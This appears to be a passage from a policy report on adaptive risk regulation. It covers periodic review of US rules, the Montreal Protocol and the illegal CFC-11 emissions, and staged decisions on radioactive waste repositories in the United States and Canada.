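Despite these limits, societies have controlled some rare and severe dangers fairly well. Parson thinks Collingridge was too pessimistic about nuclear power, which Collingridge treated as the leading case of his dilemma. Parson gives zero projected radiation deaths for Three Mile Island and, for Chernobyl in 1986, about 35 deaths soon after the accident and a projected 4,000 from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

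He attributes the record to strong control despite limited knowledge. Nobody can calculate every path to a meltdown or an air crash, but designers can add layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to the next. A fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment and share what they learn. The public dreads these accidents, so nobody seriously opposes strict rules. Some of the precautions may be unnecessary, but nobody knows enough to say which.

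Parson adds that a low death toll does not prove that people have the risk of a rare catastrophe under control, and that a few decades may be too short to tell. For reactors, he finds some further evidence of control in the many smaller failures on record. He is less sure about scientific research. Biologists paused early experiments in genetic engineering to assess the danger, and physicists assessed whether new particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Both groups went ahead and nothing terrible happened, which may reflect good judgement or luck.

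Control has been slower and more contentious when scientists discover an unsuspected way for a familiar product to do harm, as they did with CFCs in 1974. Control is also hard when the danger depends mainly on how people choose to use a technology, or when one name covers many different activities, as with synthetic biology or artificial intelligence. In such cases there may be no small set of facilities to safeguard.

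Parson proposes imposing controls earlier, before anyone knows exactly which ones are right, and giving regulators the power to tighten, loosen or redesign them as evidence arrives. He concedes that this would move some decisions from elected bodies to technical ones.

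## Rules written to be revised, and the ozone treaty

A regulator who imposes controls early and corrects them later needs a duty to review each rule and new evidence to judge it by. Most laws provide neither. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) called the exceptions "planned adaptation". In these cases, rule-makers commit in advance to reviewing the rule and pair it with a programme that produces evidence for the review. This resembles passive adaptive management, although officials seldom write down rival models of what the rule will do.

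### How often agencies revise their rules

American presidents have told agencies to re-examine old rules since at least 1978. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to review all its regulations. His review was the only early one to leave a public account of its results. Murray Weidenbaum, who had advised both Reagan and Bush on regulatory reform, found it difficult to name specific changes that came from the review.

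McCray and colleagues started from a summary of the 1992 reports, which covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only eleven initiatives worth examining. Lawyers and officials suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide measures brought the total to 32. They then checked whether each agency had carried out its initiative and changed the substance of any rule. More than half of the initiatives failed this test. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and nobody could confirm that the agencies had kept them.

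In some of the other programmes, officials scrapped or rewrote rules without finding out what the old ones had achieved. In others, they evaluated the rules but did not change them. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that anyone had adjusted as a result. The five programmes in which officials both evaluated and changed the rules dealt with air pollution, aircraft accidents, medicines already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

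The researchers were looking for promising examples, so the share among all rules must be far smaller than five out of 32, although a wider search might also have found more programmes. *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021), a later study for the body that advises the US government on administrative procedure, found that laws require periodic review more widely than people realise but that agencies do it inconsistently. Since 1980, for example, a law has required agencies to review rules that heavily burden small businesses within ten years of issuing them. In 2021 the workplace safety agency was still clearing its backlog of first reviews under that law and had never reached a second one.

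Part of the trouble may be that reviewers have several aims. Bennear and Wiener (2021) distinguish three in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*: checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning how to regulate better. They argue that governments have often assigned reviews to institutions that do not suit the aim.

### Air-quality standards

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress required it to review each limit every five years, a detail that legislators added at the last minute while reconciling two versions of the bill. The agency's staff first write a plan listing the questions for the review. They then compile the research published since the last review into a draft, which the public and a committee of outside scientists criticise. Next, the staff estimate people's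 exposure and the resulting harm, and set out the options in another document, which the committee also examines. The head of the agency then proposes to keep or change the limit, without considering the cost of compliance.

McCray and colleagues consider the reviews of particulate matter, the fine solid and liquid particles in smoke and haze, the most complete case of planned adaptation they found. The first standard covered all suspended particles, including visible soot. Studies then linked illness more strongly to small particles, so the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. It has since tightened the yearly limit for the smallest particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 12, and in 2024 to 9. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme, with guidance from the National Academies, to supply evidence for upcoming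 reviews.

Particle control is also among the most valuable federal regulations. By the cited estimates, the Clean Air Act produced about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation, and particle control accounted for 90% of those benefits, or about two-thirds of the total. The uncertainty in these estimates is very large.

The EPA has often missed its five-year deadlines, and some reviews began only after somebody sued. Staff told Bennear and Wiener that the work improved after about 2006, when a standing team began to follow the research continuously instead of assembling for each deadline. The procedure does not fully protect the scientists' independence. In 2018 the EPA dissolved the specialist panel that was helping with the particle review, and in 2021 its new leaders dismissed the members of the main committee. In November 2025, under another administration, the agency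 asked a federal court to strike down its own limit of 9.

### Accidents, medicines and diets

In aviation, reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to travel to an accident. Staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, may help collect the facts, but the board excludes them when it decides on the probable cause. The board then issues recommendations, which the FAA can decline.

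Congress created this separation after officials failed to act firmly enough on a near miss. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew landed safely. The board recommended changes to the design, but the FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In 1974 the same kind of failure brought down a DC-10 near Paris and killed everyone on board. The following year the board became fully independent of the Department of Transportation. By the 2010 survey it had issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had carried out more than 80% of them, which is a measure of the board's influence but not of the lives it has saved.

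The programme for medicines was weaker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied largely on doctors to report side effects, but busy doctors first had to suspect their own prescriptions. After the painkiller Vioxx was found to cause heart attacks, the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2006 that the FDA review everything known about each new drug five years after its launch. Nutrition panels at the National Academies had once updated their standards about every five years, but their core funding ended in 1995. A 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government sponsors. As in ecology, money to produce knowledge ran short while the rules that depended on it stayed in force.

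In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work apart from those who set the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that planned adaptation generally came from outside the agency, usually from Congress. AI companies, by contrast, write and revise their own safety policies. Agencies have understandable reasons to resist. People may not comply with a rule that could soon soften, officials who change course look weak, and reviewing an old rule takes money from writing a new one. Even groups that dislike a rule seldom press for regular review. The researchers guess that firms prefer a poor rule to a changing one, while public-interest groups fear that firms will outspend them at every review.

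### Ways to force a revision

Since agencies rarely volunteer, legislators have tried several ways to make them look again:

| Device | What starts the revision | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | The calendar | US air-quality limits | Agencies miss the date or review without changing anything |
| Expiry clause | The rule will lapse unless legislators renew it | US farm programmes | Deadlock can end a useful protection |
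| Trigger | A measured value or event | Dutch flood defences | Managers have to tell a real change from noise |
| Staged licence | Results from the first users | Some new medicines | Early users bear the risk, and withdrawal is slow |

Fixed review dates work better than vague instructions to review a rule "periodically", partly because citizens can sue when an agency misses a date. Bennear and Wiener list 23 provisions in American law with a stated interval, from one year to eight. Twelve set it at five years, and such laws typically give no reason for the interval. Bennear and Wiener argue that it should be shorter where conditions change quickly and longer where reviews cost more.

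A simple model shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose that each review costs *C*, including the disruption to everyone affected, and that the yearly loss from an outdated rule starts at zero and grows by *g* every year. With *T* years between reviews, the average yearly cost is

*C*/*T* + *gT*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/*g*). If *C* is 10 and *g* is 0.8, the best interval is five years and the average cost is 4 a year. Reviewing twice as often or half as often would raise it only to 5, so legislators can afford to be roughly right. If conditions changed four times as fast, the best interval would halve.

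An expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, puts more pressure on officials than a review date does. American farm programmes are due for renewal about every five years, though in practice it often takes six or seven, and the Department of Agriculture puts serious effort into the reviews because the programmes could otherwise end. But a protection may also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. In July 2023 the federal government lost its authority to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants because Congress had not renewed the law.

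Triggers depend on measurements instead of dates. The International Risk Governance Council's conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) describes how Dutch officials start preparing work on a flood defence as soon as monitoring shows that it has reached a "signal standard". They also review the standards themselves every 12 years, in case the trigger is wrong. The FAA had a signal that was easier to collect, because drone operators were already sending it requests for exemptions. When many operators asked to be exempted from the same rule, staff took this as evidence that the rule was out of date, and the requests supplied data for a new one.

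Under a staged licence, a regulator first approves a product for a small market, then widens or withdraws the approval as results come in. Under the European Medicines Agency's "adaptive pathways" approach, the patients who stand to gain most can receive a drug early, and their results inform the next decision. Withdrawing an early approval can be hard. In 2011 the FDA provisionally approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker run another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

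### What revision costs

Firms that expect a rule to change may delay investing in equipment to comply with it. Bennear and Wiener point out that some may resist complying, hoping the next review will relax the rule. They add that the prospect of review can also help a rule pass, since opponents know they will have another chance.

A scheduled review invites lobbying, and its outcome may depend on who is in office. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025 and promised a review midway. Oil then became much cheaper than the planners had assumed, which weakened part of the economic case and was a real reason to reconsider the targets. In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, the EPA confirmed its part of them. In April 2018, under President Trump, it reversed that decision and found them too strict, and in 2020 the government cut the required yearly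 improvement from about 5% to 1.5%.

Reviews of air-quality rules have both tightened and relaxed limits, although critics of flexible rules fear that revision will only loosen them. Kenneth Oye told the IRGC conference that firms worry that rules will only get stricter, while regulators worry that admitting doubt will strengthen calls for deregulation. Rules can stay too strict when nobody reviews them. When metal casting was poorly understood, regulators required extra metal in cast parts as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains.

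IRGC's *A short introduction to ‘Planned Adaptive Regulation’* (2015) answers the complaint that adaptive regulation makes rules less predictable. It argues that science and markets change whatever the law does, so a rule that never changes is likely to end in a sudden overhaul after a crisis, which is harder to plan for than a scheduled review. This argument is less persuasive when reviews run years late. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. McCray and colleagues were more cautious and suggested reserving it for cases with major factual uncertainty or very high stakes, both of which were present in the depletion of the ozone layer.

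### How governments revise the Montreal Protocol

Under international law, states must keep their treaties, although a fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes release them. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, is one of several agreements with their own provisions for revision, so its parties can change its terms without relying on that exception. When 24 states and the European Community signed it in September 1987, scientists had known about the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica for two years but had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. The signatories agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of three halons, which are used to fight fires.

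This would not have been enough. If *B* is the amount of a gas in the air, *E* the amount people release each year and τ the average time a molecule survives, then

yearly change in *B* = *E* − *B*/τ

For CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, τ is about 52 years. In the late 1980s the air held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, so sunlight destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year, while people released more than 300,000. If people had halved those releases, the gas would still have accumulated. Holding the concentration steady required a cut of at least two-thirds.

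The treaty made it fairly easy to tighten the controls later. Its parties must reassess them at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and cost. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries concerned, who can tell governments which uses already have a substitute. In March 1988 a separate panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

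Governments can then adjust the treaty or amend it. An adjustment changes the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers. Parties propose it six months before a meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of both the richer and the poorer countries voting. In practice, the parties have decided by consensus. An adjustment binds every party about six months after official notice, without ratification by national parliaments, so a government that objects has to comply or leave the treaty. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

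| Meeting | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Richer countries to end CFC production by 2000 | Adds two solvents and creates a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Brings that date forward to 1996 | Adds HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 1997 | Brings the end of methyl bromide in richer countries forward from 2010 to 2005 | Requires licences for imports and exports |
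| Montreal, 2007 | Poorer countries to end nearly all HCFC use by 2030 instead of 2040 | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | Adds HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The second route is much slower. Governments first proposed controls on HFCs in 2009 but did not agree on them until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment, and the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

Poorer countries had little reason to join at first. They had used few CFCs, and their people were just beginning to be able to afford refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out until the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of converting, for example, a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Seven richer and seven poorer countries govern the fund, and it has spent several billion dollars. The parties also banned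 trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined.

### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow insulating foam. Poorer countries had until 2010 to stop making it, and reported production worldwide had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leaked it. Around 2010 the air held about 5.4 million tonnes, and sunlight destroyed about 104,000 tonnes a year. The total was falling by roughly 50,000 tonnes a year, so leaks must have been adding about 54,000. As the old foam ran out of CFC-11, the decline should have sped up.

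The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed after 2012. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that emissions had risen by about 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. They concluded that a change in the circulation of the stratosphere might explain up to half of the apparent rise, but other evidence suggested a new source. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by half, consistent with greater emissions in the north. Air rich in CFC-11 had also begun to reach the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii together with other industrial pollutants. Montzka's team inferred that someone, probably in eastern Asia, was making the gas again without reporting it.

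The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, both downwind of China, with computer models that traced the path of each air sample. They found that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because most of the world's land is beyond the range of any such station.

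Chinese authorities inspected foam factories across the country and closed illegal plants, although the stocks they reported finding were tiny compared with the emissions. The exact cause of the decline that followed is uncertain, but Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to the average before the rise. Emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. But the illegal foam still in walls and refrigerators holds somewhere between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out over decades.

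The treaty already banned the production, so the parties did not need to revise it. They needed a way to notice the breach. The production figures that governments submit had missed it completely, and the measurements that revealed it came from research networks that national science agencies run for their own purposes. Even so, the first published warning came about five years after the emissions began.

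### Solved or managed?

According to the 2022 expert assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments keep their present policies. The World Meteorological Organization repeated these dates in September 2025, and the next full assessment is due by the end of 2026. Recovery is slow because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. If all emissions of CFC-11 stopped today, half of the gas now in the air would still be there in 36 years. Weather also obscures the trend, and the Antarctic hole lasted unusually long each year from 2020 to 2023.

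Ozone depletion has a recognisable end state that nearly all governments agree on, so it is more like smallpox than nuclear weapons. The CFC-11 episode is the best evidence on whether the hazard returns if effort stops. Some manufacturers went back to using a banned chemical when it was cheap and enforcement was weak, so part of the problem still needs ongoing management. That part should shrink as factories that can use the old chemicals close and newer substitutes become cheaper.

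Other causes of ozone loss are further from a solution. Nitrous oxide, much of it from fertilised soil, now does more damage to ozone than any other gas that people emit, and the treaty doesn't control it. The treaty also still allows chemical companies to make some ozone-depleting substances as ingredients for other products, and some of the gas escapes. Governments have nearly solved the problem they took on in 1987, but the ozone layer will need monitoring for at least another forty years.

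Substitutes probably did the most to make revision easy. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC found that a solvent from citrus peel, or sometimes no cleaning at all, worked as well. Each such discovery left fewer firms with a reason to oppose the next adjustment. The same governments regulated methyl bromide under the same procedures, but American strawberry growers had no equally good way to kill pests in the soil, and they obtained exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. The substitutes for CFCs also included HFCs, some of which warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so governments had to amend the treaty again at Kigali.

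It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter. Governments could track the chemicals by monitoring a limited number of plants, and the large producers expected to sell the replacements. The illegal trade after 2012 was harder to track because it involved many small foam workshops.

Measurement mattered most for enforcement. CFC-11 has no natural source and survives long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere, so a scientist in Hawaii can detect a breach on another continent without the permission that arms inspectors usually need. Methyl bromide also comes from the oceans and burning vegetation, so a rise in its concentration would be much harder to blame on anyone.

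## Radioactive waste: deciding in stages that can be reversed

Engineers who bury spent fuel can proceed in small steps, learn from the digging and the first containers, and keep the option of taking the waste out again. They cannot check every year whether the burial will work, as governments could check the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air.

The National Research Council's *One Step at a Time* (2003) is the most direct transfer of adaptive management from ecology to a technological hazard. An expert committee wrote it about geological repositories, which are mines several hundred metres deep where operators seal long-lived waste behind a series of barriers. The committee took the word "adaptive" from Holling's 1978 book on environmental management and agreed with him that the method is little more than common sense. It called its own version adaptive staging.

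### Linear and adaptive staging

In linear staging, managers fix the end point and the route at the start, and use the stages as milestones for checking progress, cost and schedule. They change the plan only when events or compelling evidence force them to. In adaptive staging, managers agree on the goal, begin with a provisional plan, and choose each stage based on what they learned from the last. Suppose the first hundred containers are in place and the rock turns out to be wetter than expected. A linear manager would look for a repair that saves the design and the opening date. An adaptive manager would already have scheduled a review in which returning to an earlier design was an option.

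The committee listed seven attributes that a programme must have simultaneously to count as adaptive. Systematic learning means writing down the open questions before each stage and designing the stage to answer them. Flexibility is the willingness to reconsider earlier decisions. Reversibility means that managers can actually return to a previous stage, so they need a fallback, such as surface storage for containers they have removed. Transparency lets outsiders follow a decision while managers are making it, and auditability lets them reconstruct it afterwards. Integrity requires managers to report results accurately and identify their assumptions. Responsiveness requires a schedule with enough time to act on what they learn.

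Stages end in what the committee called a decision point, which is a process rather than a moment. The organisation building the repository works through seven steps:

1. Gather and evaluate the information acquired so far.
2. Develop options for the next stage, including a return to an earlier one.
3. Update the safety assessment for each option.
4. Publish the findings.
5. Discuss them with the people affected.
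6. Decide.
7. Publish the decision and the reasons for it.

Managers can add a decision point whenever new information makes one necessary, and work can continue while they go through the steps. A decision to go back gets the same scrutiny as a decision to go forward. The committee expected reversals to become less likely as knowledge accumulated, but wanted them to remain possible until the project was complete.

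Managers of radioactive waste, unlike those of the duck-hunting programme, don't assign weights to rival models. They also can't compare twelve repositories the way an agency might compare twelve lakes. The most important result, whether a repository leaks in the distant future, will come too late to affect any decision, so managers have to learn from things they can measure within decades, such as how water moves through the rock, how fast metal corrodes and how the ground responds to heat.

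### The safety case

The safety case connects those short-term measurements to the long-term claim. It is the full collection of arguments that a repository will be safe, including calculations of how much radioactivity might escape. The National Research Council wanted it to include an explanation of how the barriers work that non-experts can follow, the assumptions behind the calculations, and a direct discussion of what scientists do not understand. The council borrowed its definition of a safety case from the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, which concedes that nobody can rigorously prove such a case.

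Some of the arguments draw on natural uranium deposits. At Cigar Lake in Saskatchewan, a rich body of uranium ore has lain more than 400 metres underground for over a billion years, surrounded by clay, and geologists found almost no trace of it at the surface. This is good evidence that clay can hold uranium in place, but weaker evidence about a particular repository, because deposits that washed away are no longer there to be found.

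Builders reassess the safety case at every decision point, partly to catch a series of small choices that each seemed harmless but together made the design unsafe. They need not redo every calculation. The committee was more interested in whether confidence in each barrier was still justified.

Sweden made such a reassessment of its repository plan, which relies on copper canisters. Some researchers in Stockholm had reported that copper corrodes even in water without oxygen, contrary to the standard view. In January 2018 a Swedish court advised the government not to approve the repository until the company had shown that the canisters would last. The company submitted more evidence, the nuclear regulator remained satisfied, and the government approved the repository in January 2022. Similar disputes have ended programmes elsewhere, but Sweden's continued.

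### When staging suits a project

The committee also proposed twelve questions for deciding whether a project needs adaptive staging. If most of the answers are yes, it probably does. To illustrate them, the committee scored two American space programmes that had used something close to linear staging, and then repositories:

| Question | Apollo | Space Station | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the project unprecedented? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
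| Is the goal controversial? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are the methods controversial? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are there significant uncertainties? | No | No | Yes |
| Are the consequences of each action uncertain? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the consequences develop slowly? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are the real or perceived risks high? | No | No | Yes |
| Is money limited? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is action required, but without an emergency? | Yes | No | Yes |
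| Does the public distrust those in charge? | No | Mixed | Yes |
| Does the public expect to take part? | No | Mixed | Yes |
| Are the institutions likely to change? | No | Yes | Yes |

Apollo landed people on the Moon on schedule. In 1984 NASA promised the space station within a decade for $8 billion, but by 2002 it expected to spend more than $40 billion on a much less capable one. The committee's scores fit these results, but it already knew the results when it gave the scores. It rated Apollo as having no significant uncertainty and no high risk, which is odd, particularly as three astronauts died in a fire on the ground. The committee admitted that weighting the questions is a matter of judgement. Some of its members thought the risk from a repository was small compared with other hazards, while others thought nobody could estimate it well enough to say.

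The questions are most useful for identifying when not to use the method. In a war or an imminent disaster, a fast, top-down decision may be better than a careful one. Spent fuel is less urgent, because operators can store it for decades, and the committee saw no evidence that storing commercial fuel on the surface was less safe than the alternatives.

The committee acknowledged weaknesses in its proposal. It called adaptive staging untried and cited Lee's sceptical review of adaptive management in ecology. The public must already have some trust in managers to accept a project whose course is not fixed in advance, and successive generations of managers must keep the organisation's commitments. Opponents could also deny a project the money for reversibility and then attack it as irreversible.

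### Yucca Mountain

The United States had mostly done the opposite. In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several sites and to start taking spent fuel from reactor operators in January 1998. In 1987 Congress dropped the comparison and, over Nevada's objections, directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain in that state, which left no second site to fall back on.

Planners had chosen the mountain partly because it was dry, but in the 1990s researchers found signs that some rainwater might have reached the depth of the repository within about fifty years. The department relied increasingly on metal barriers and added titanium drip shields to the design to keep water off the containers. The National Research Council mentions the drip shield as a missed opportunity. The department could have treated it as an unplanned decision point and gone through the seven steps,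 which include the choice of going back. Instead, it added the shield because it judged that the design needed one to meet its targets.

The department applied for a construction licence in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, calling the project unworkable rather than unsafe, and Congress stopped paying for the licensing work. By then the government had spent about $15 billion. It has since paid reactor operators billions more in damages for missing the 1998 date.

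It is hard to say how much of this would have been prevented by adaptive staging. Nevada opposed the site from the beginning, and one of its senators was Senate majority leader when the project ended. More geological study would not have changed either fact. But the step that proved hardest to undo was a political decision, which Congress made in 1987 before the department had finished studying any site.

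### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The United States does have one operating deep repository. Since 1999 the Department of Energy has buried waste from its nuclear weapons work at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), 655 metres down in a bed of salt in New Mexico. The waste is mainly tools, clothing and sludge contaminated with plutonium, and gives off far less heat than spent fuel. The salt creeps slowly into the filled rooms and will eventually seal them, so retrieval gets harder every year regardless of what anyone decides.

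Congress required a form of planned adaptation here. Until the repository closes, the department must show the EPA every five years that the site still meets the standard for containing the waste for 10,000 years. The EPA first certified the site in 1998 and had recertified it four times by 2022. Each application updates the evidence. Because of the oil boom around the site, for example, the department has had to raise its estimate of how often future drillers might pierce the repository.

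On 14 February 2014, a waste drum burst underground and released plutonium and americium. The drum held nitrate salts, which staff at the Los Alamos laboratory had mixed with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. The instructions should have called for a mineral litter, because nitrates and plant matter can react and heat up. An air monitor detected the release and the ventilation switched to filters, but a little contamination leaked past them to the surface. About twenty workers took in small doses.

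The department put no waste underground for almost three years. It started checking whether the chemicals in each type of waste were compatible, sealed off the contaminated rooms and began building a larger ventilation system. It also abandoned the southern end of the mine, where crews had not been able to maintain the roof properly and parts of it fell in. New Mexico obtained a settlement of about $74 million for violations at WIPP and Los Alamos.

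The five-yearly reviews had not prevented any of this. They assess whether the closed repository will hold its waste for millennia, whereas the accident originated in a packing shed and happened within fifteen years of the repository's opening. The department submitted its next recertification application a few weeks after the release, and the EPA approved it in 2017, since one burst drum had little bearing on the 10,000-year calculation. The accident changed the operation far more than any scheduled review had. The harm was tolerable because the amounts released were small and the managers could stop operations. The cause was the kind of error the committee had warned about eleven years earlier, a minor decision made on narrow grounds.

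### Canada's Adaptive Phased Management

Canada has gone furthest in making adaptation the official plan. An earlier scheme for deep burial stalled in 1998, when a federal panel found the concept technically sound enough but lacking broad public support. In 2002 Parliament passed the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act. The act created the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the owners of the waste pay for, and required it to study three options: deep burial, storage at the reactors and storage at one central site.

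In 2005 the NWMO recommended a combination of all three, which it called Adaptive Phased Management, and the cabinet endorsed it in 2007. The fuel stays at the reactors while the organisation finds a site and builds a repository, and operators could still retrieve the fuel for a long period after burial. NWMO's *Triennial report 2023-25* (2026) describes the plan as both a repository in suitable rock and a "phased and flexible" process for developing it, supported by continual learning.

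The search for a site was the most reversible part. In 2010 the NWMO invited communities to come forward, and 22 had done so by 2012. Any of them could leave, and the NWMO could drop any whose rock was unsuitable. Two areas remained in 2023. In November 2024 the NWMO chose the Revell batholith, a body of granite-like rock in northwestern Ontario, after the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to let the project proceed to regulatory review. Wabigoon Lake is also running its own assessment.

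The project description appeared in January 2026. According to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public notice* (2026), the repository would take about 5.9 million bundles of used fuel, each roughly the size of a fireplace log. It would operate for about 160 years, a period that includes construction, filling, monitoring and closure. Events since then have moved along two tracks:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
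|---|---|
| 18 March | The agency decides that a further assessment is required and refers the project to an independent panel |
| 24 June | The federal government begins considering the project for a list of projects in the national interest |
| 3 July | The impact assessment formally begins |
| September | The government publishes notice of the possible listing |
| 14 October | The nearby city of Dryden announces its opposition to the listing |

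The March decision was close to automatic. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of early decision with reasons* (2026) found that the project might harm the environment, health or social and economic conditions, and by law every nuclear project of this type must go to a panel anyway. NWMO's *Regulatory process* estimates that hearings will be held in 2029, a decision will follow in 2030 and construction will start in 2033.

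The listing could matter more. World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026) quotes the government as saying that it would shift the regulators' attention "from 'whether' the project should proceed to 'how' it will proceed". That would remove the option of rejecting the project, without which the coming decision point would not be a real choice. The Government of Canada's *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act* (2026) adds that nuclear safety law would still apply in full, so a refusal on safety grounds seems to remain possible, but a refusal because people in the region do not want the repository would become much less likely.

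The cabinet was to decide in the autumn, but *Full vetting on waste plan urged* (Fort Frances Times, 5 November) reports that the government has extended the comment period from 26 October to 15 January. Opposition groups attribute the extension to the more than 1,000 comments already received.

### Objections from First Nations

The most serious dispute about the project is over whose agreement it needs. The NWMO sought the consent of one First Nation and one municipality. According to Policy Options (2025), the Assembly of First Nations, the national body, had issued a report just before the NWMO chose the site, arguing for consent from "all impacted First Nations", including those along the transport routes and in the same watershed.

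Eagle Lake First Nation considers the site to be within its own territory. In December 2024 it asked the Federal Court to overturn the choice, arguing that the NWMO had wrongly rejected the First Nation as a possible host. Its chief, Bernadette Wabange, told NWONewswatch that the dispute is with the NWMO and the federal government, not with Wabigoon Lake. By January 2026 the impact assessment was under way, but the court had not set a hearing date.

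Eagle Lake's lawyer, Kate Kempton, told The Narwhal that this order of events harms her client, because the more money people spend on a project, the harder it becomes for a judge to order it to end. The NWMO replied that it remains open to working with Eagle Lake and has to deal with both processes at once. Kempton's argument applies to adaptive staging generally, because a formally reversible step can become irreversible in practice as contracts, jobs and reputations come to depend on it, well before any waste arrives.

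The Government of the Anishinaabe Nation in Treaty #3 (2026), which represents 28 First Nations in the region, objects that the project description ignores its land-use law, under which no development may proceed without the Nation's authorisation. It also objects to the procedure, in which the impact assessment agency posted 1,233 pages on 5 January, asked for comments on the summary by 4 February, and offered the Nation $3,000 to review the pages. A programme that does this falls short on responsiveness, which is on the National Research Council's list.

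Canadian courts have recently given such objections less weight. Under the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, states should ensure that no hazardous material is stored on Indigenous lands without free, prior and informed consent. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal held that the nuclear regulator had no duty to apply the declaration when it approved a different facility, for low-level waste, at Chalk River. Torys, the law firm that represents the NWMO against Eagle Lake, expects the Supreme Court to hear a related case in 2027 (*Kebaowek*, 2026).

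### Burial or rolling stewardship

Some critics reject the goal of burial as well as the staged procedure for reaching it. They prefer rolling stewardship, a term that Gordon Edwards of the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility has promoted. In this approach, the waste stays where people can inspect, repair and repack it, and each generation trains the next to take over, until somebody finds a way to make the waste harmless. Burial is meant to end the need to manage the waste, but supporters of rolling stewardship doubt that it will and think people should keep managing it.

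The case for burial rests on how long the waste lasts. Its supporters point out that the barriers work without maintenance, while a surface store needs guards, money and new containers for longer than any government has lasted. Hindustan Times' *Finland has a fix for nuclear waste* reports that about 70% of the world's nuclear waste is in cooling pools or dry stores, which are vulnerable to decay and the weather. It quotes an official at Finland's nuclear regulator who expects, at worst, barely detectable leaks from the country's Onkalo repository during the next glacial period, in about 60,000 years. Another argument is that, in fairness, the people who used the electricity should deal with the waste. The NWMO says Canadians have told it the same, though it was reporting on its own consultations.

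Critics answer that nobody can check the calculation behind the 60,000-year figure. *Summary of the Summary of the Integrated Guidelines* (2026), a post on the anti-nuclear site nuclear-news, objects that the NWMO would stop monitoring after about 160 years although the hazard lasts for several hundred thousand. It adds that if the copper corroded away in year 161, the problem would fall to someone else. Nothing known about copper suggests that it would fail so soon, but the post is right that a leak from a sealed repository would be hard to detect and very expensive to repair. Fairness to later generations can also support the critics, since burial reduces those generations' choices as well as their work.

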